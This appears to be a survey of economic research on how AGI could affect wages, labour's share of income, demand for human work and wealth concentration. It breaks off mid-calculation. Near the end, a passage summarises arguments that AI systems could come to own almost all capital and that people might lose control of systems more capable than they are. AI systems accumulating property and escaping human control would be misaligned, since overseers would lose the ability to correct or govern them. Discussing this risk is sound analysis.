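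Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, replies that progress must eventually end. If productivity grew 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, more AI systems drive up the price of land and energy, and wages fall.

Without AGI, wages can't stay below what a person needs to live, because the workforce would shrink. AGI removes this floor if it can do the same work with less energy than a human body needs. Companies could then pay more for land to power computers than people could pay for land to grow food.

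Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Land is unlikely to cause this within 20 years, given the numbers above. Barnett also describes a faster route, in which companies build AI hardware much more quickly than the railways and factories that make workers productive. But Barnett thinks AI-driven innovation could well keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, so the 1 in 3 guess depends on which of these two effects is larger, and nobody has measured either.

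### The cost of replacing a worker with compute

Restrepo (2025) studies long-run wages in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work and that the stock of compute grows without limit.

In this model, a type of work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless more of that work is done or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it, which may be true of hospitality, crafts and academic economics. Since the number of people is fixed and the need for bottleneck work keeps growing, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Firms may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, because automating it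 isn't worth the compute.

If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

output = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is what one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, more compute makes workers more productive. Afterwards, the two simply add up, and each worker earns

wage = A × the compute needed to replace that worker.

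For example, if a unit of compute produces $2 an hour and a nurse's job takes 15 units, the nurse earns $30 an hour. A hospital wouldn't pay more, because it could rent the compute instead. If it paid less, a competitor could hire the nurse and use the freed compute elsewhere. People in supplementary jobs that firms haven't automated earn less than their replacement cost, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

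In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income is at most H/(Q + H), where Q is the available compute and H is the computing power of all human brains. This limit approaches zero as Q grows. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, which puts H at roughly 10^26 to 10^28 for eight billion people. If Q reached 10^54, one estimate of the compute civilisation could eventually have, workers would receive less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all income.

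The same arithmetic suggests that labour's share could stay high for some time. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate. If that capacity doubled every ten months, as the stock of AI chips has been doing, it would match all human brains in 14 to 19 years, when labour's share could still be a half. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the chips of early 2026 could run 10 million virtual researchers, which would shorten the time to about eight years. Neither figure is a forecast, because an AI system may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

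In this model, the effect of better software on wages depends on which jobs it applies to. If it halves the compute needed for every job, each unit of compute produces twice as much and wages stay the same. But nurses' pay falls by about half if only nursing needs half the compute, unless nurses can move to other work.

Scientific progress raises wages for everyone. Suppose AI does research, compute grows by 20 percent a year, and technology improves a third as fast as compute grows. Wages then grow by 6.7 percent a year and output by 26.7 percent.

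#### Whether workers as a group could lose

Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI. A representative group of workers could leave the AGI economy and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive market their wages must be worth at least that much. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs land or another scarce resource, because the group would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Even then, the sum of wages and land rents would rise.

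In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gain to workers much less certain. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no compute, whereas today's workers already rely on partly automated production. A group that left the AGI economy would want to keep using today's machines, which AGI might have made much more expensive to rent. Korinek and Suh's parameters illustrate the difference between the two baselines. Full automation cuts the wage from 1.4 to 0.5, but 0.5 is also what people would earn if machines could do nothing.

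Some workers could lose pay even if total wages rise. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, although pay in each occupation dips for a while as firms automate some of its tasks. If compute is plentiful and software is the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as the software works. Workers whose skills AI can't yet match can then earn a large premium, but they lose it suddenly when AI can do the last of their tasks. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, because tasks differ enormously in how much compute they need.

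### Falling wages, stagnant wages and a falling share

A fall in labour's share, stagnant wages and falling wages are different predictions, though discussions of AGI often treat them as one. Trammell uses three simple production functions to show why they differ. The table assumes one worker, and each cell gives the wage followed by labour's share.

| Machines | Imperfect substitutes: (√K + √L)² | Perfect substitutes: K + L | Perfect substitutes and a scarce resource: √(K + L) |
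|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 0.35 (25%) |
| 100 | 11 (9%) | 1 (1%) | 0.05 (0.5%) |
| 10,000 | 101 (1%) | 1 (0.01%) | 0.005 (0.005%) |

Labour's share approaches zero in every column. This requires only that machines can keep output growing without more human work and that investors keep building them. With a fixed workforce, a falling share means only that wages are growing more slowly than output, so pay can still rise fiftyfold, as in the first column.

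Wages stop growing only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in whatever work people still do and technology stops making that work more productive. In Restrepo's model, wages level off only in the version without scientific progress.

Wages fall only if there is some further cause. One possible cause is a scarce resource, which in the last column takes half of all income, far more than natural resources earn today. Automation could also move faster than investment, as in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, or investors could move their capital out of the equipment that people use. In Trammell's example of this last case, some firms use only machines and others use machines and people. If the machine-only firms become twice as productive and capital's share in the other firms is 40 percent, enough capital moves to cut wages by 37 percent. To prevent this, technology in the firms that employ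 people has to improve about two-thirds as fast as in the machine-only firms.

Even before full automation, AI can lower labour's share of income without lowering wages. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above about 3. In the paper's main example, 10 percent more AI raises wages by 0.35 percent and output by 1.38 percent, and labour's share falls by about 1 percent.

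Some people argue that comparative advantage will protect wages. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI system is better at both, but cooking a meal takes it as long as writing five reports. A person can therefore cook a meal and trade it for up to five reports, instead of spending the hour writing one. On this argument, there is always some work worth giving to people.

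But this argument is about gains from trade, and Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that it doesn't show how the two sides divide those gains. Barnett adds that wages could be too low to buy food even if the argument holds. Restrepo also rejects the idea that some essential work would be done only by people. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it produces both goods and sets their relative price, and AI would be the larger partner.

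Comparative advantage does guarantee that people who trade with AI owners are no worse off than if they worked only with what they own. In the example, the cook needs a kitchen. A cook who owns one can keep cooking even if rents rise, but a cook who rents may lose the site to a data centre company that will pay more for it than the cook can earn there.

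## Whether demand for human work could keep labour's share high

For some purchases, buyers care whether a person or a machine does the work, but most models of full automation assume they don't. People who go to a concert usually want to see human musicians, so a robot that played every note identically would not be a perfect substitute. Trammell uses the term "human-intrinsic goods" for goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. If people spent enough on these, labour's share could stay high even after machines could do every job.

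### How a mild taste for human services could dominate spending

Trammell works through the argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people consume only machine-made goods (K) and human services (L), and their utility is

u(K, L) = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

This is a weak preference for human services. They can add at most 1 to utility, while machine goods can add up to 10, so people could live well without any human services.

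Consumers divide their spending so that the last dollar adds the same utility wherever they spend it. The ratio of prices therefore equals the ratio of marginal utilities, which are 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human services. The next table increases the quantity of machine goods while holding human services at one unit per person, since the number of people is fixed.

| Machine goods per person | Price of one unit of human services, in machine goods | Labour's share of spending |
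|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine goods doubles, but the value of one more unit falls by a factor of about 150, so spending on machine goods falls sharply relative to spending on people. This eventually happens whenever the utility from machine goods has a ceiling. In the borderline case of logarithmic utility, each doubling of the quantity halves the value of one more unit, so the shares of spending stay constant.

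Human services are also a luxury in this example. At the prices in the third row, someone with 38 percent of the average budget buys none, someone with an average budget spends 52 percent of it on them, and someone with ten times the average spends 81 percent. Labour's share can therefore rise even if technology makes people and machines more productive by the same proportion, because everyone gets richer and human services take a larger share of spending.

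Standard growth models make two simplifying assumptions that prevent demand for human work from keeping labour's share high. The first is that there is only one kind of output, which people can either consume or turn into machines. Labour is then a bottleneck for both uses or for neither. Trammell separates the two uses, so that machines can build machines without human labour while consumers still want human services. The machines then multiply fast enough to lose most of their value. The second assumption is that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions, which economists call homothetic preferences. This makes it easy to add up different goods into total consumption, but it excludes luxuries, which take up a larger share of people's budgets as they get richer.

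Trillions of robots would not necessarily earn more in total than a few billion people, as the podcast host Patel explained in a June 2026 interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. Computing's share of income, for example, has fallen even though the number of transistors in the world has risen at least a trillionfold.

### Why machine-made goods might keep their value

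Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. The example works only if people tire of machine goods quickly, and Trammell gives several reasons they might not.

Some goods that don't require labour will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and products under patent. People could spend money on any of these instead of on the human services in the example. Mining alone is 1.2 percent of US GDP, while all of arts, entertainment and recreation is 1.1 percent, and wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

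Other goods keep their value because buyers compete with each other. Suppose two companies are fighting a lawsuit over $100 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal work. Each does best by spending $25 million, whether an hour of legal work costs $500 or five cents. Cheap AI lawyers would therefore greatly increase the amount of legal work without reducing spending on it. Trammell's list of such contests also includes defence, cybersecurity and marketing. In some, extra effort may eventually become useless, for example when more legal argument can no longer change how strong the evidence is. But if the larger army almost always wins, extra weapons may never lose their value, and military spending could take a growing share of income.

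People may also satisfy some wants very slowly or not at all, such as the desire for more years of life. Philanthropy is another example, since a utilitarian who valued creating happy artificial minds would always have a use for more machines. Some rich people also compete over who owns the most. Once machines can build machines, two such people could be enough to push capital's share towards 100 percent.

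Human services also take up time, which stays scarce however rich people become. Suppose a person spends a fraction h of the day on entertainment by people and the rest on entertainment by machines, with utility

u = (1 − h) × N × (1 − e^(−K)) + h,

where N is the quality of the machine entertainment. Once N × (1 − e^(−K)) is above 1, the person chooses no human entertainment, even if it is free. Trammell compares this to people who prefer driverless taxis and wouldn't take a ride with a human driver at any price. The all-or-nothing result depends on every hour with people being equally enjoyable. If the first hour is worth more than the tenth, people would cut back on human entertainment without giving it up.

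#### New products

Trammell's most important reason is that people keep inventing new things to buy. Consumers do tire of particular products. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, cites artificial light, which became 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s and is now a tiny part of the economy. But Imas also lists things that earlier generations never imagined wanting, such as air conditioning and video games, and suggests that AI could add virtual reality and life extension.

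To represent this, Trammell lets the ceiling on utility from machine goods rise as inventors create new products. Utility from these goods becomes N × (1 − e^(−K/N)), where N is the ceiling. If N doubles each time K doubles, the value of one more machine good doesn't fall, and labour's share goes to zero.

Trammell suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Today people still spend almost none of their income on singers, because they now buy cars and smartphones. Trammell also notes that Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50 percent of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20 percent today, even though people drink much more soda, because companies kept inventing other drinks.

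A 2023 study of the US by the economist Joachim Hubmer tests the argument more directly. Hubmer found that machines had become cheaper relative to consumer goods and that richer households spent a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive products. Both forces favour labour in Trammell's example. Labour's share fell anyway, because technology kept making capital more useful. This doesn't prove that the same will happen after AGI, but it shows that a taste for labour-intensive products may not be enough to stop labour's share from falling.

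### The case that people will keep paying for people

The technology analyst Ben Thompson is more optimistic. His *AI and the Human Condition*, published on Stratechery, replies to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in which Trammell and Patel argue that robot owners will receive all income once labour is no longer a bottleneck. Thompson points out that farming employed 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1 percent now, and that the new jobs included some nobody could have predicted, such as professional podcaster. Listeners value a podcast because a particular person is speaking, mistakes included, and he expects plentiful AI art to make human art more desirable. He also accuses Trammell and Patel of inconsistency, because if people will still envy each other in a world of abundance, they will also still want each other's company and work.

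The farming precedent is weak evidence because former farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. After full automation there would be no such jobs, and demand for human work would depend only on customers preferring that a person do it.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas makes a more detailed case for what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for human involvement. When automation makes ordinary goods cheap, people have more money left over, which they spend on different kinds of things. Imas cites a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which attributes over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

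In the interview with Patel, Imas says ballerinas are the wrong example. Machines could take over a doctor's insurance forms and phone calls while patients still paid extra to hear a diagnosis from a person. Starbucks tried to automate more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and is hiring more baristas. Imas accepts that labour's share may shrink but expects it to remain substantial.

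Imas cites the nearly 50 million people in the US who work in education, care, hospitality and similar services as evidence that the relational sector is already large. But most of them have these jobs partly because no machine can do the work yet. Nobody knows how many parents would pay extra for a human teacher if a robot taught just as well.

Trammell replied in the comments on Imas's essay that today's rich are a poor guide to a richer future because they can only choose from today's products. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of income spent on performers is still close to zero. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether machines will produce new things people want faster than people tire of the old ones. Surveys could measure how much people would pay to keep a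 person in a particular service, as Imas proposes, but they can't measure demand for products that don't exist yet.

### What experiments show about the preference for people

Imas argues that demand would keep growing because people want what others can't have. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested this with real purchases. In one experiment, 118 people could bid for a custom T-shirt. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could take part and $5 when the experimenter had barred a few people at random. In another, 100 people bid for an art print, and the median rose from $4 to $6 if 40 of them would lose the chance to buy it. Imas's later essay describes the effect as a rough doubling, which fits only the first result. Both experiments show a taste for exclusivity, but neither compared human work with machine work, so they don't show a preference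 for human work.

Later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel extended this to AI by having people bid for art prints. According to Imas, people valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, and an AI-generated print 21 percent more. Imas made a stronger claim to Patel, saying that the number of copies made no difference for the AI print.

Many other studies have shown people the same work under different labels. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a review of these studies, reports that people like paintings less and consider them less valuable when they believe AI made them. In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

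But a large experiment with real payments found no such preference. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while an AI model designed other games on its own. In the first study, players were willing to pay an average of 37 cents for a game designed by a person and 47 cents for one designed by AI. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI's. Across the studies, players would pay an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two figures was well within chance.

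The findings may conflict because the products differ. People buy an art print to own it, and its value can depend on who made it and how many copies exist. Players spent about a minute on each game, and an AI agent had written the code for every game, so human designers directed the work rather than crafting the games themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann also didn't test cases where the buyer knows the worker, as patients often know their nurse.

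Even a reliable premium for human work wouldn't guarantee a high labour share. If people will pay 50 percent more for a human-made chair and the machine-made one costs $2, the carpenter gets $3. In Trammell's example, human services have no machine-made equivalent, so their price isn't tied to one. None of these experiments tests whether people would keep giving up more and more machine goods for the same hour of human company.

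### Physical work that machines can't do

Labour's share could also stay high for a reason that has nothing to do with preferences. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, can take far more computing power than things they find hard, such as mathematics. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, uses this to challenge Restrepo's conclusion that labour's share approaches zero. In Bara's example,

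output = (cognitive work)^0.5 × (physical work)^0.5.

With this function, each kind of work earns half of all income, however much of that work is done. If machines do all the cognitive work but people remain essential for physical work, labour's share stays at 50 percent forever. This holds only if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is exactly one. At any other value, labour's share would drift towards 100 percent or zero.

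The result is permanent only if some essential physical task can never be automated, or if computing power stops growing before it can replace people. The first condition is hard to defend, since human brains and bodies do all of these tasks with finite resources. When Bara assumes that automating physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as automating cognitive work, machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. Labour's share is one half between those two dates and zero by year 100.

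These dates are unreliable. Bara's example sets the world's computing capacity at 10^22 operations a year, but the paper's own estimate is 10^22 a second, about 30 million times as much. Changing only this would bring the takeover of physical work forward to about year six. But the example also has the equivalent of only half a million full-time workers, and a realistic workforce would take longer to replace.

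Progress in robotics would shorten the period further. At Bara's growth rate of about 22 percent a year for computing power, a thousandfold cut in the computation that physical work needs would end the period 35 years sooner. Robots also need cheap and reliable hands, motors and batteries, so a shortage of these could protect physical workers even if computing power were plentiful. Good enough robots would remove this protection completely, but they couldn't replace human performers for an audience that wants to see people.

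### Who would receive labour's share

A high labour share wouldn't necessarily mean good wages for most people. Trammell notes that the earnings of a few top entertainers could account for it, while everyone else's wages shrink relative to the economy, as in standard models of full automation. If labour received 60 percent of total income but stars took five-sixths of that, all other workers would share 10 percent of total income.

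How widely the money spread would depend on what kind of human work people wanted. Millions of fans can watch the same footballer, and a podcaster like Thompson can also reach a huge audience at almost no extra cost. A nurse or childcare worker can look after only a few people at a time, so strong demand for human care would employ many people. Most of the experiments, however, are about art and entertainment. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to the mid-level creative jobs that many people do now, but are less sure about markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

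## What theory says when people own unequal amounts of capital

Suppose AI triples an economy's output, from 100 to 300, while labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. Total wages stay at 60, and income from capital rises from 40 to 240. Whether most people gain anything depends on how much capital they own.

The next table shows this for ten people who each earn a wage of 6 and consume their whole income. The last two columns give the gain in consumption-equivalent welfare, as a percentage of everyone's original consumption.

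| Who owns the capital | Income of each of nine people | Income of the tenth | Welfare gain, log utility | Welfare gain, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 10 → 30 | 10 → 30 | 200% | 200% |
| The tenth person owns 70%, the rest share 30% | 7.3 → 14 | 34 → 174 | 111% | 94% |
| The tenth person owns everything | 6 → 6 | 46 → 246 | 18% | 1.2% |

In the bottom row, the owner's income rises more than fivefold and nobody else gains. With γ at 2, the owner was already so rich that the extra 200 adds only about as much welfare as a 1 percent raise for everyone. In the middle row, each of the nine owns only 3.3 percent of the capital, but that share is enough to nearly double their incomes. Most of the possible welfare loss therefore comes from people owning nothing, and much less from unequal stakes among people who all own something.

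The table holds ownership fixed. In several models, automation also changes who owns the capital, usually by concentrating it.

### How automation can concentrate wealth

Textbook growth models, like Caselli and Manning's proof that workers gain from new technology, assume that savers will supply any amount of capital at the same long-run return. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, drop this assumption. In their model, a fraction p of households lose their wealth each year, for example because an investment fails or an heir spends everything, and start again with only their wages. Because fortunes keep disappearing, households have to keep building new ones, and they do so only if saving pays well enough. The long-run return is

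return = discount rate + p × γ × net capital share.

The discount rate measures people's impatience, γ is the parameter from the utility function, and the net capital share is capital's share of income after subtracting wear and tear. When automation raises this share, the return rises permanently.

A higher return makes the surviving fortunes grow faster. Their growth rate works out at p × net capital share, if one counts the value of future wages as part of wealth. Suppose 4 percent of households lose their wealth each year. The other fortunes then grow by 1 percent a year if the net capital share is 25 percent, and by 3 percent a year if it is 75 percent. Fortunes that grow faster get larger before something destroys them. If everyone earns the same wage, the richest 1 percent of households receive a fraction

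0.01^(1 − net capital share)

of all income. That is 2.5 percent of income when the net capital share is 20 percent, 10 percent when it is 50 percent, and 40 percent when it is 80 percent. Moll and colleagues studied past automation, not AGI, but their formula for the return holds for any production function with constant returns to scale.

In Moll and colleagues' model, when the capital share rises, most of the increase in inequality comes from ownership of capital becoming more concentrated. Economists often give a simpler explanation, that capital income is more unequally distributed than wages, but Moll and colleagues find that this effect is small.

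The higher return also comes at workers' expense. With constant returns and competitive markets,

productivity gain = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the rental price of capital.

Suppose automation raises productivity by 2.5 percent and capital's share of income is 34.5 percent. If the rental price of capital stays the same, wages rise by 3.8 percent. If the rental price rises by 10 percent, capital owners receive more than the whole gain, and wages fall by about 1.5 percent.

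Moll and colleagues simulate automation that raises capital's share from 34.5 to 43 percent, as happened in the US between 1980 and 2014. Output rises by 11 percent and the return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent, but average wages end up 1 percent lower. In the textbook version of the model, average wages end up higher.

In a more detailed version of the model, with risky investments and workers who differ in their exposure to automation, the automation of routine jobs explains about 75 percent of the rise in inequality among top US incomes since 1980. That figure is probably too high, because the calibration assumes that automation caused the whole fall in labour's share of income, though housing and mark-ups may have caused part of it. The return on government bonds has also fallen since 1980, which seems to contradict the model. Moll and colleagues reply that the relevant measure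 is the return investors earn on all their wealth, which they estimate has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

### When young workers can't afford to save

Automation could also leave later generations with less capital. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) uses an overlapping-generations model in which each person lives for two periods. The young do unskilled work, consume half their wages and invest the rest in machines and in their own skills. When old, they live off the income from both and leave nothing to heirs. Machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers but make skilled workers more productive.

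The next table shows what happens when machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive. The welfare figures are the geometric mean of a person's consumption in youth and old age.

| | Before | When the machines improve | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a young worker | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 22.7 |
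| Lifetime welfare of those who are young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 |

The improvement nearly triples output at first. People who are old at that moment own all the machines and skills, so their lifetime welfare almost doubles. But young workers' wages halve, so they save less, and the next generation has fewer machines and skills. Output then falls back to 25 percent above its original level, and every later generation is worse off than before the improvement, by the equivalent of losing 20 percent of consumption throughout life.

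Wages fall in this model only if machines can replace unskilled workers easily enough. The elasticity of substitution between the two must exceed the elasticity between skilled work and everything else, divided by skilled workers' share of income. If the second elasticity is 1 and skilled workers earn 40 percent of income, the threshold is 2.5.

Sachs and Kotlikoff also show that a change in ownership can reverse the result. Suppose the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old when the machines improve, maintains them and pays the income from them to each new generation of young workers. Wages still fall to 2.03, but the welfare of later generations rises to about 16, almost three times its original level. The generation that gave up the machines is still much better off than it would have been without the improvement.

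Whether better robots hurt later generations depends on how much people save and how much the robots improve. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that harm is more likely when the saving rate is low. In some versions of their model, small improvements make later generations worse off but large ones make them better off.

In *Robots Are Us*, a related model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, software competes with the programmers who write new code. Imas reports that when software lasts longer, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below where it started. The capital stock shrinks by 65 percent and wages fall by 25 percent. At a much higher saving rate, the same change makes people permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds would have time to react.

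If people lived forever, capital shortages would correct themselves, because scarce capital earns a high return, which encourages saving. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, shortages persist because the young can save only out of wages and the old spend everything they own. In practice, many people leave money to their children, which would protect the capital stock but also make a person's wealth depend mainly on their parents' wealth.

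### Why inequality might keep growing after full automation

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in a 2013 book that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. He thought only strong redistribution or shocks such as wars interrupt this process. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right after full automation.

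Trammell and Patel argue that it was wrong about the past because capital and labour were complements. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that strongly supports this view for the US. In the earlier example where capital grew tenfold and the elasticity of substitution was 0.5, the total income of capital owners fell from 40 to about 10, while workers' income more than doubled. When the rich accumulated capital, they lowered the return on everyone's capital and raised wages, which tended to reduce inequality. Inequality could still grow for other reasons.

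Once machines can replace people in all kinds of work, that correction disappears. With an elasticity of 2, the same tenfold increase raises owners' income from 40 to 236. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, the return on capital doesn't fall at all, and wages don't rise.

#### How small differences compound

Even if everyone then behaved identically, income would be very unequal. Trammell and Patel measure this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

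Trammell and Patel expect a higher figure than 0.75, because people don't own the same mix of assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and existing houses contribute nothing to building robots. The rich own most company shares, which would gain much more value.

Inequality would stabilise at this high level if everyone saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks to their wealth. But the rich save more. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one saves 80 percent of its capital income while the other saves 50 percent. At a return of 5 percent, the first family is about twice as rich as the second after 50 years. At a return of 20 percent, which could be possible once machines build machines, it is 14 times as rich. If the first family has better investments and earns 22 percent while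 the second still earns 20 percent, it is 28 times as rich.

The rich may well have access to better investments. They can pay for better advice, and they can invest in young companies that don't yet sell shares to the public. Private companies hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. Economists mainly attribute this rise to the growing importance of assets such as unpublished technology, which small investors can't easily evaluate. AI could narrow the gap in access by making such companies easier to value or by helping small savers pool their money, but Trammell and Patel doubt that AI would close the gap.

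At present, new fortunes displace old ones because people without much capital start successful companies and receive a large part of their value. If AI systems did the entrepreneurs' work, the owners of those systems would receive that value instead. Wages also let people in each generation build wealth without an inheritance, by saving part of their pay. Trammell and Patel argue that without significant wages, a person's place in the wealth distribution would depend on how much wealth their parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its fortune could almost never rebuild it, so rich families would have more reason to put their wealth into trusts that stop their heirs from spending it.

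Charitable foundations could also grow without limit. In the US they have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 20 percent and spent only the minimum would still grow by about 15 percent a year.

#### Countries that stop catching up

The same reasoning applies to countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they have plenty of workers with too little equipment. A factory that moves to a poor country can make those workers several times as productive. Trammell and Patel argue that poor countries lose this advantage when factories don't need workers, a point they credit to Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz.

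If one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000, and both earn the same rate of return and save at the same rate, the first stays 20 times as rich. The poorer country's income can still grow very quickly, but the gap no longer closes. Natural resources would help only a few countries, because these resources provide about 5 percent of global income and foreigners own many of them, including about half of those in South Africa.

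This argument is less certain for countries than for families. Governments can borrow, buy foreign shares, or attract investment and tax it. A poor country with cheap land and sunlight might attract many robot factories, although most of the profits would go abroad unless its own people or government owned part of the factories.

### Whether the premises hold

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Albrecht mainly objects that a rising capital share need not approach 100 percent, while accepting that AI could raise it to 60 or 70 percent. As long as people's work keeps some value, the share can approach 100 percent only if capital grows without limit. Investors add machines only while the return covers wear and tear, obsolescence and the compensation they require for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers require a 3 percent return, each dollar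 of machines has to produce 33 cents a year forever, however many machines are added. If the return ever falls below that level, investors stop adding machines, and labour keeps some share of income.

Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. But when old machines become obsolete because new ones are cheaper, each dollar saved also buys more machines. Suppose machines produce 30 cents a year per dollar of their price, and the price of an equally capable machine falls by 25 percent a year. After four years, a dollar buys machines that produce about 95 cents a year. Obsolescence would therefore not stop accumulation for long unless the value of what machines produce fell as fast as machine prices, which could happen if land or energy ran short or people tired of machine-made goods.

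The day after Albrecht's post, Trammell clarified what "full automation" means in the essay. Machines would be plentiful and could make everything people value, or a close substitute for it, so production would not require people. Some people might still work, even for very high wages. This answers the objection that a labour share near zero requires people to be worthless, but it doesn't establish that capital would keep growing. Trammell has also become less definite about the capital share. In the June 2026 interview with Patel, he said full automation could move it in either direction, though he still expects it to rise.

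Albrecht and the blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, doubt different premises. Zvi agrees that inequality would grow without limit if Trammell and Patel's assumptions held, including several they don't state. One is that people would continue to own the capital. He argues that if the biggest fortunes go to whoever saves most and invests best, and AI systems can own property, AI systems would end up owning almost everything. Without property rights, they would find it hard to do business. Zvi also sees little reason to expect existing property rights to survive such a large change, or people to keep control of systems much more capable than they are. And if AI cured ageing, few rich people would die and leave an inheritance.

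These objections limit what Trammell and Patel's reasoning can predict, though they don't make it invalid. The argument describes how wealth would be distributed among human owners if law and human control continue, but gives no evidence that they will.

Trammell and Patel discuss whether democracy could survive once most people's work is unnecessary. They suggest ordinary people might keep some political power because many could still do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. Zvi prefers the reply of the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects AI to make people's capacity for violence as negligible as the value of their work. If Kulveit is right, a majority that wanted to redistribute wealth might be unable to enforce redistribution.

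#### Does inequality matter if everyone is rich?

Zvi also questions whether extreme inequality would be a problem. Patel argued that even if everyone had $10 million a year, it would be hard to justify letting early investment choices decide forever who owns galaxies. Zvi disagrees, and would happily let other people own galaxies in return for great wealth and an end to ageing.

The welfare measure used in growth models partly supports Zvi's view. In Jones's example with γ = 2, utility can't exceed 7, and someone who consumes 200 times today's average already has 6.995, so owning a galaxy would add almost nothing. Log utility has no maximum, but each doubling of consumption adds the same small amount. Inequality therefore lowers welfare most when the people at the bottom are still poor, as in the bottom row of this section's first table.

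But the measure leaves out wealth's effects on politics, which Zvi considers the best reason to worry about inequality. Very wealthy people could use their money to influence elections or the media, and so prevent the transfers that would make everyone else rich.

### Whether concentrated income could shrink the economy

In the models so far, the economy sells everything it can produce. A common worry is that if machines take most jobs, too few people will be able to afford the products. Imas examined when this could make output fall.

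For output to fall, income has to move from people who spend most of it to people who spend little, and the rich also have to want only a limited amount, however cheap goods become. In his simplest example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. People also spend 38 in total regardless of their income. With labour's share at 60 percent, output is

38 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 100.

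Now AI cuts labour's share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Cheaper goods raise the fixed part of spending, but only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output becomes

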